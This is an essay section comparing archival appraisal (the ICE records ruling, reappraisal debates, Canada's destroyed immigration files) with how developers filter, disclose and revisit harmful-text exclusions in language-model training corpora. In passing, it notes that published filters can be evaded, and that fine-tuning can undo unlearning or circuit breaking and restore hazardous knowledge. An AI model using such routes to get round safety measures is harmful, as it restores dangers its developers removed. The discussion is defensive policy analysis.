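The second lawsuit concerned records of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people for immigration offences. In December 2019 the National Archives approved an ICE schedule that allowed the destruction of records about the treatment of detainees (Judge Amit Mehta, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives*, 2021). ICE would have kept files on sexual abuse and assault for 25 years, reviews of deaths in custody for 20, and reports on detention monitoring for 3.

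Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a group that campaigns for open government, and others sued the National Archives. Their complaint alleged that the archives had never properly assessed the records' research and historical value, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives*.

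On March 12, 2021, Mehta ruled that the approval was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual US legal test for an official decision made without adequate reasons. CREW's *Judge stops ICE from destroying records of abuse* quotes his two grounds, that the archives had failed to evaluate the records' research value and had failed to address significant and relevant public comments.

Mehta (2021), in *Order*, granted each side's motion in part, a narrower ruling than CREW's headline might suggest. He cancelled the schedule for five groups of records: the sexual abuse files, the death reviews, the monitoring reports, files on detainees held in segregation, and records of ICE's telephone line for detention complaints. He sent them back to the archives "for further consideration of the research value". He didn't order anyone to keep the records permanently, so the archives could still approve their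 destruction if they gave adequate reasons.

It seems right to demand this of corpus builders too. Outsiders will often disagree about whether a memoir or a forum thread belongs in a corpus, and no procedure will settle that for everyone. But they can reasonably expect a builder to state what the text was worth and to consider and answer serious objections. A builder who writes only that a page was "unsafe" has not stated its value, much as the archives did not state the value of the detention files.

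Greene could act because Congress had told archivists which records to keep, and because the law partly protects people whom an agency's work directly affects. But nobody has a comparable legal claim over most private companies' corpora, so an author who thinks a filter wrongly removed her memoir usually cannot challenge the decision in court. What she can learn about it depends on what the developer chooses to publish, or on disclosure laws.

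### What model developers disclose

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model from the company Reflection. The report is more than 150 pages long and gives a lot of detail about what the company removed from its training data, but very little of that detail concerns harmful text.

| Kind of filter | Criteria | Amount removed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of web pages | Describes the scoring method and how staff chose the rules | In the partitions other than non-English text, 52.7 trillion tokens fell to 19.5 trillion after one set of filters and 9.7 trillion after another | Compares the classifiers with human judgments |
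| Repetitive pages from scanned documents | Lists the signals | Not given with the error rates | Precision 89.5%, recall 92.0%, 0.06% of clean pages wrongly flagged |
| Sexual and other harmful content, personal data | Names broad categories | Not given in the safety section | Not given in the safety section |

The safety section of Reflection's report covers all the pretraining filters in one paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates, filtered content that was "not safe for work" and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It also removed other personal data that it considered unnecessary or undesirable "on integrity grounds", but doesn't explain that phrase. Reflection says future filters will include detection tailored to individual harms. A reader can't tell from this paragraph whether Reflection looked for weapons information, or how it would have handled a court judgment full of slurs.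 The report lists contributors, but the paragraph names nobody as responsible for the filtering decisions.

Reflection has shown that it can measure text lost by mistake. It found that a common set of filtering rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its mathematics, code and science pages, so it built separate filters for them. It also tested its quality classifier on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. That is close to the test a harm filter needs, but *Beam Model Technical Report* gives only a combined score for the set, which doesn't show how well the classifier did on the taboo pages.

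The company also records reasons for exclusion when it has a practical use for them. Its software lists the PDFs it can't process in a table, with the reason for each. During training, staff logged every failure and restart so that later shifts could look up earlier fixes. A similar table for pages that a harm filter removes would require no new technology.

Reflection is not unusual. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey found ten models whose reports gave no method for handling harmful text. Some research papers report more, and Minder and colleagues and *Deep Ignorance* at least gave the amount of text their filters removed. Developers tend to publish what they needed to measure to build or study the model, and few have needed to know how much harmless text a harm filter removes.

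### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company describes its main types of data, names large public datasets and lists the web domains it scraped most heavily, which for a large company means the top 10% by amount of content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

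The template covers exclusion only for illegal content. Companies have to describe in general terms how they kept it out of the training data, for instance with block lists or classifiers, but not how much they removed or how often they were wrong. Most choices about harmful text concern legal material, such as the memoir and, in most countries, the laboratory protocol, and companies don't have to explain those choices in the template. The list of domains doesn't reveal them either, because a site that the company blocked looks the same as one it never crawled.

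The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, including how a company cleaned and filtered its data. This is much closer to what an auditor would want. The Commission's AI Office can request the documentation, but the public doesn't see it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, the approximate number of data points and whether it contains personal information. They must also state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and why. A harm filter would seem to count as cleaning, so the law covers exclusion a little more broadly than the EU template does. But a developer could probably comply with a sentence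 such as "We filtered the data to remove harmful content." Developers don't have to report how much text they removed, the filter's error rates or the names of responsible staff, and the bill sets no penalty of its own.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers can object that their filters are trade secrets. This objection has some merit for quality filters, which can make a model cheaper to train, but Reflection described its quality filters at length. Harm filters probably give a smaller commercial advantage, and a company can publish totals and error rates without releasing its code.

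A company that won't publish more can let outside auditors see the unpublished material in confidence. Archivists were able to review the FBI's files, which held much more sensitive secrets than any filter does. FBI staff covered informants' names with small pieces of masking tape and put tax information, grand jury testimony and some wiretap material in labelled envelopes. The archivists could read the rest. Wald and colleagues later held that Greene had no authority to order the archivists to inspect tax, grand jury and surveillance material, so the review had limits. But the archivists chose the files themselves, and a company should let its auditors do the same, because the public would learn very little from an audit of documents that the filter team had picked.

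A more serious objection is that disclosure helps people evade filters. Someone who knows the word list can change spellings to avoid a match, and someone who wants a model to learn propaganda can test drafts against a published classifier. Delaying disclosure offers limited protection because builders often reuse a filter on the next crawl, but they can publish a word list or classifier once they have replaced it. Figures for volume and error are safe to publish immediately, since knowing that a filter missed 11% of abusive threads doesn't tell anyone how to write a thread it will miss.

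Records of hazardous text that was removed need stricter treatment. A list of every page that a weapons filter removed would help someone planning a poisoning find instructions, even if the filter was old. Auditors should see such a list, but the public should get only totals, error rates and examples of harmless pages removed by mistake.

Keeping a log takes little storage. Reflection had 97 billion web documents after it removed exact copies. If a harm filter flagged 1% of them, and the builder stored 300 bytes for each one's address, score and rule, the log would take up about 0.3 terabytes. One saved copy of Beam during pretraining took 7.7 terabytes. Reading samples and answering comments takes more effort, because people have to do it. Organized groups could send thousands of identical complaints, but a builder can answer each distinct argument once, however many people make it.

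Publicly naming the responsible staff is risky because racists may harass people who decide whether to exclude racist text. A senior manager who has accepted the role can sign the decision publicly, while auditors learn who did the work. A signature from "the safety team" is not enough, because no individual then has to defend the decision.

### A model record

The record below is for an invented decision, with invented figures. A builder would write one record for each rule rather than each document, so a large corpus might need a few dozen.

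| Entry | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Number 14, November 3, 2026: abusive English forum threads | Everyone |
| Purpose of the corpus | To train a general English model that can recognize abuse and explain its history | Everyone |
| Material | Whole threads that the abuse classifier, version 3, scores above its threshold; forums run by museums are exempt | Everyone; only auditors see the threshold and the classifier |
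| Harm to prevent | The model abuses users or helps them harass others; it reveals private addresses | Everyone |
| Value at risk | Evidence of how people voice hatred; replies that rebut it | Everyone |
| Action | Remove 19 in 20 flagged threads, chosen at random; keep the rest whole with harm tags, after deleting private addresses | Everyone |
| Amount | 10 million of 400 million threads flagged; 9.5 million removed | Everyone |
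| Acceptable threads removed | Reviewers read 1,200 flagged threads and found 18% acceptable, give or take 2 points; about 1.7 million acceptable threads removed | Everyone |
| Errors by group | In a separate sample of 400 flagged threads in African American Language, 31% acceptable | Everyone |
| Abusive threads missed | 26 in a random 10,000 unflagged threads, or about 1 million in all; the filter found about 89% of abusive threads | Everyone |
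| Effect on the model | Small models trained on the filtered text recognized abuse 0.4 points less well; models trained on the same text differed by up to 1.1 points | Everyone |
| Disagreement | Four of twelve panelists wanted a separate threshold for African American Language; the builder had too few labelled examples to set one and is paying for 2,000 more | Everyone, without the panelists' names |
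| Comments from outside | A museum objected that its visitors' forum quotes racist letters; the builder exempted museum forums | Everyone |
| People responsible | The manager who approved the rule, by name; the engineers who proposed it | Everyone sees the manager's name; auditors see the rest |
| Removed threads | Address, date, score and rule for each one; the text stays in the original crawl | Auditors, and researchers who apply |
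| Next review | November 3, 2027, or when the purpose of the corpus changes | Everyone |

A record like this makes the filter's mistakes easy to see. A reader can work out that the filter removed more than one acceptable thread for every five abusive ones, and that it made mistakes much more often on text in one variety of English. The builder may decide that the rule is still worth using, but has to record that decision under a manager's name.

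The manager who signs shouldn't belong to the team that built the filter, and should read some of the removed threads first. Outside auditors should be able to draw their own sample and compare the error rates they find with the published ones. For the laboratory protocol, the builder would use the same entries but describe the material more vaguely in public and let only auditors see the removed passages.

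## Revisiting the decision

A review date is useful only if the corpus builder is prepared to change the decision. Archivists disagreed for years about whether to reopen their own appraisal decisions, and the archives that now do so follow rules that a corpus builder could adopt.

### No right to stay on the shelf

Rapport (1981) argued in *No Grandfather Clause* that an archive should not keep records it would reject today just because an earlier archivist accepted them.

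Rapport worked at the US National Archives, where he had found records that nobody had really appraised. Some came from the US Railroad Administration, which ran the railways during the First World War. The archives took its files in a hurry because it was about to lose its offices, and recommended that somebody study the General Counsel's claims later. More than forty years passed before Rapport did. He found nothing worth keeping in 400 feet of files and recommended destroying them all.

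He wanted archives to review their holdings every twenty to thirty years, with the burden on whoever wanted to keep a record. The reviewer would ask three questions:

1. Would the archive accept these records if someone offered them now?
2. Is there a reasonable expectation, and not just a conceivable one, that somebody with a serious purpose will ask for them?
3. If the reviewer is wrong, will that person or scholarship in general be badly hurt?

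Rapport's examples show how much appraisal judgments can change. In 1946 an archivist wanted to keep almost 700 feet of records from the Wage Adjustment Board, a wartime agency. The archives took in 175 feet. A reviewer in the 1970s cut that to 24, and Rapport thought less than half of the 24 would be enough. He saw this as progress, but a sceptic could take it as a sign that the next reviewer will disagree too.

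Benedict, an insurance company's archivist, made roughly that objection. She argued that a reviewer can't discover that a record was wrongly accepted, only that he now disagrees with the person who accepted it. Because ideas of value keep changing, regular review would destroy records by "transitory criteria". Her example was the sources for *Montaillou*, Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's celebrated history of a medieval French village. She wrote that earlier archivists would have destroyed these sources centuries ago if they had judged them by how often people used them. She also thought it circular to say that a record costs too much and is therefore not worth the cost. Under that test, archivists could discard a bulky collection before a smaller, less valuable one.

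Rapport had conceded the most serious difficulty: a record that fails even one review is lost. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a valuable series, the series has about a 60% chance of surviving ten reviews. He answered that most public records are destroyed after a single appraisal anyway, which is true but doesn't make repeated review any safer for the records that were kept. His better answer was to have a panel take a last look at doubtful cases and a "public defender" check the reviewer's reasoning against the records themselves.

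Benedict did allow a broad review when an institution's criteria had been unsound, rather than sound but misapplied. She also thought archivists should reconsider old records when related new ones arrived, since the new ones might make the old redundant. Both exceptions fit pretraining unusually well. A filter applies one criterion to billions of documents, so a flaw in that criterion is a systematic error of the kind she had in mind. Each new crawl also brings in documents related to those already collected, as a new delivery of records does in an archive.

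The profession has mostly accepted Rapport's position, with more safeguards than he proposed. The Society of American Archivists (SAA) approved rules for reappraisal in 2012, and the revised version, *Guidelines for Reappraisal and Deaccessioning* (2017), describes the practice as responsible but underused. Archivists should first find out why the institution accepted the material, including what its collecting policy was at the time. They need approval from the institution's administration, and they must never discard anything secretly or to satisfy a personal prejudice. They can keep the material, remove it, or defer the decision for one to five years and record the new date. If they remove it, SAA usually prefers transferring it to another institution over destroying it. The archive then permanently keeps its notes on the decision and any collecting policies it has since replaced.

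### Canada's immigration forms

In 1985 the Canadian government asked a judge, Jules Deschênes, to find out whether Nazi war criminals were living in Canada and how they had got in. After the war, immigrants had signed an application form with questions about their past, including any military service. If someone had lied on the form, the government could try to prove fraud, withdraw their citizenship and deport them, as the United States was already doing. But officials had been routinely destroying the forms.

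Public anger focused on the destruction of Canadian immigration files. The news agency JTA reported in *Thousands of Canadian Government Files Containing Evidence on Nazi War Criminals* that officials had destroyed the files between February 1982 and September 1983. During that period, in June 1982, police arrested Helmut Rauca, the first suspected Nazi war criminal against whom Canada had taken action. In correspondence from 1984, police called the destruction either a culpable act or "a monumental blunder".

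Deschênes found that it was neither. According to his conclusions, which Hayward quotes in *Working in Thin Air*, the files would not have helped much, because they contained nothing about an immigrant's landing or military past, and the staff had followed an authorized routine. If there was a blunder, it was that senior officials had never ordered an exception. The forms with the wartime questions had stayed overseas and were never in those files. The police's own security service had been destroying its copies.

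Hayward represented the national archives at the inquiry, so he had a reason to play down the loss. He points out that the 40 to 50 million forms would have needed far more space than all the other government records in the archives. He also cites a government lawyer's opinion that prosecutors could still prove their case without the form. But the lawyer was describing the worst position a prosecutor could be in, so it seems to me that the missing forms made the cases harder to prove, though not impossible.

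The rule to destroy the forms was reasonable when officials adopted it. The police have had a policy for investigating suspected Nazi war criminals since 1962, and from then on somebody could have ordered the immigration service to keep whatever forms survived from the first postwar years. That would have taken far less space than keeping them all. But nobody was responsible for noticing that the rule no longer suited the circumstances.

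The one useful intervention happened because an attentive records manager, who knew that new selection criteria were coming, warned the archives before the 1982 destruction began. An archivist was then able to save a sample of 1,093 files. After the inquiry, the government agreed to keep new applicants' signed answers until the applicants were dead or could safely be presumed dead. It had also promised to destroy nothing relevant during the inquiry. Together with a similar promise to an earlier commission, this stopped the federal police from disposing of any records for more than seven years, so a hold on destruction, though easy to impose, also needs an end date.

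### Which mistake is final

An archivist who is unsure about a record has good reason to keep it, because the archive can discard it later but can't recover its only copy once it's destroyed. Nearly the reverse is true of hazardous knowledge in a model. If a developer leaves out a virology paper, a user can still paste it into a prompt, or the developer can train the model on it later. But once the model has been trained on the paper, the only sure way to remove that knowledge is to train a new model without it.

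Developers have tried to avoid that expense through unlearning, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is discouraging. *Deep Ignorance* found that training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, a related method. The same articles did not teach biology to the filtered models, so they can't have been the source of the knowledge that came back. That knowledge had presumably remained in the circuit-broken model.

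Rathi and Radford's medical experiment also suggests that removing tokens on a subject makes a model harder to retrain on it than suppressing the subject after the model has learned it. The evidence is much less clear for ordinary document filtering, so a builder who drops whole documents may end up with a model that is not much harder to retrain than one with the subject suppressed.

Adding knowledge later seems to take fairly little training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, less than a thousandth of their original training text. Even if a full repair took ten times as much, it would add under 1% to the training text. A developer who has excluded too much could therefore probably restore the missing knowledge without much more training, though a determined attacker could probably defeat the filter the same way.

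The contrast between archives and models fails in several places, most importantly when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer then can't remove or correct knowledge in other people's copies. Archives have a similar problem, since they can't recall photocopies that readers made before a file was closed. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add refusals, block a topic or replace the model quickly, so a mistake in including a doubtful document is much easier to undo. Anthropic's experimental GRAM method, which confines dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the model, might make more inclusions reversible, but the developer has to decide what belongs in that part before training and remove it before publishing the weights.

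Omissions are also harder to repair when the model mainly needs an ability rather than a set of facts. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered models were still worse at recognizing toxic text than less filtered ones, perhaps because, as Li and colleagues would argue, they had formed only a weak representation of it. Neither study tried a very large amount of later training, which might repair the damage, but for now it is safer to assume that it would not.

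A developer in doubt should therefore lean toward excluding hazardous steps, especially if it plans to publish the weights. It should also lean toward including some abusive text, and text that discusses abuse, from the start.

### Keeping the excluded text

All of this assumes that the builder still has the text. The court judgment will probably be available in ten years, but the forum may have closed, which would make an omission as final as one in an archive. The builder should keep excluded documents in a restricted store, each with its removal log entry, including its score. At 10 kilobytes each, 9.5 million removed threads would take up only about 95 gigabytes.

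Some material should not go into the store. The builder has to delete images or text that are illegal to hold, and can keep at most a digital fingerprint of them so that the next crawl excludes them automatically. The builder should also remove private addresses from a thread before storing it. A collection of weapons instructions would attract thieves, so the builder may do better to keep only links to papers that are safely available in journals.

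Keeping the text also largely answers Benedict's objection, because a record no longer has to survive every review. If a reviewer with poor judgment or a passing enthusiasm excludes the memoir from one model, the next reviewer can put it back.

Developers need to keep the criteria too, as SAA recommends for old collecting policies. For a filter, this means keeping the written standard, labelled examples, classifier and threshold together under one version number. Without them, a later team could see that version 3 had flagged a document but couldn't work out why.

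### When to look again

A review on a fixed date catches slow changes. Canada's experience suggests the corpus builder should also name the events that would reopen a decision early and who must watch for them.

| Event | What to reconsider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new threat | Text that the filter lets through | Chemists report that a step once thought harmless makes a poison easier to produce |
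| A new use | The purpose of the corpus, and so the value of excluded text | A company that trained an arithmetic tutor decides to sell comment moderation |
| An audit result | The threshold, or the criterion itself | Reviewers find that the filter mostly removes acceptable text by one group |
| A much larger model | Whether the exclusion still improves the model | A quality filter that helped small models holds back a big one |
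| A plan to publish weights | Anything kept because the developer could suppress it later | A model that refuses questions about the protocol still knows the steps |
| A source about to disappear | Who holds the excluded copy | The forum's owner announces that it will close |

A new threat may justify an immediate hold on a class of text while experts examine it. The hold should lapse after a stated period unless someone gives reasons to renew it. The Society of American Archivists warns that deferred decisions can become an excuse for doing nothing.

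Each new generation of models is the natural time for a full review, because the builder has to assemble a corpus anyway. That also answers Benedict's complaint that most archives can't spare the staff to go back over old decisions. Reviewers can start with the threads on which the old and new filters disagree. Suppose version 3 of a filter flagged 10 million threads, and version 4, run on the same threads, flags 9 million, of which 8 million are the same. The new version would release 2 million threads and flag 1 million that the old one didn't. Reviewers could read 400 threads from each group to find out whether the changes are improvements.

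They should also read 400 of the 8 million threads that both versions flag. These exclusions are the most likely to go unexamined, since two filters trained on similar labels will make many of the same mistakes. Reading all 1,200 threads would take 120 hours, with three readers per thread and two minutes per reading.

Rapport put the burden of proof on keeping records because he thought archivists had an incentive to keep them. Archivists seldom get into trouble for keeping useless records, he observed, but colleagues remember the one who threw away something valuable. Corpus builders have an incentive to exclude text, because journalists will notice a slur in a model's output and hardly anyone will notice that a memoir is missing. The burden should therefore fall on whoever wants to renew an exclusion. The test should be lighter for hazardous steps, where waiting for proof could be dangerous.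 Rapport's public defender would also be useful here, as a reviewer from outside the filter team whose job is to read the excluded text and argue for its release.

The builder can guard against drifting standards by running every version of a filter on the same small set of documents, including the five specimens. If version 4 starts to flag the memoir or pass the protocol, the builder finds out before training and has to explain the change or fix it.

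Reversing a decision to include or exclude text does not change models already in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can make restored documents available through search or add a refusal for a newly recognized danger. People running an older model from published weights will get neither unless they install an update, and someone who wants the dangerous version has good reason not to install it.
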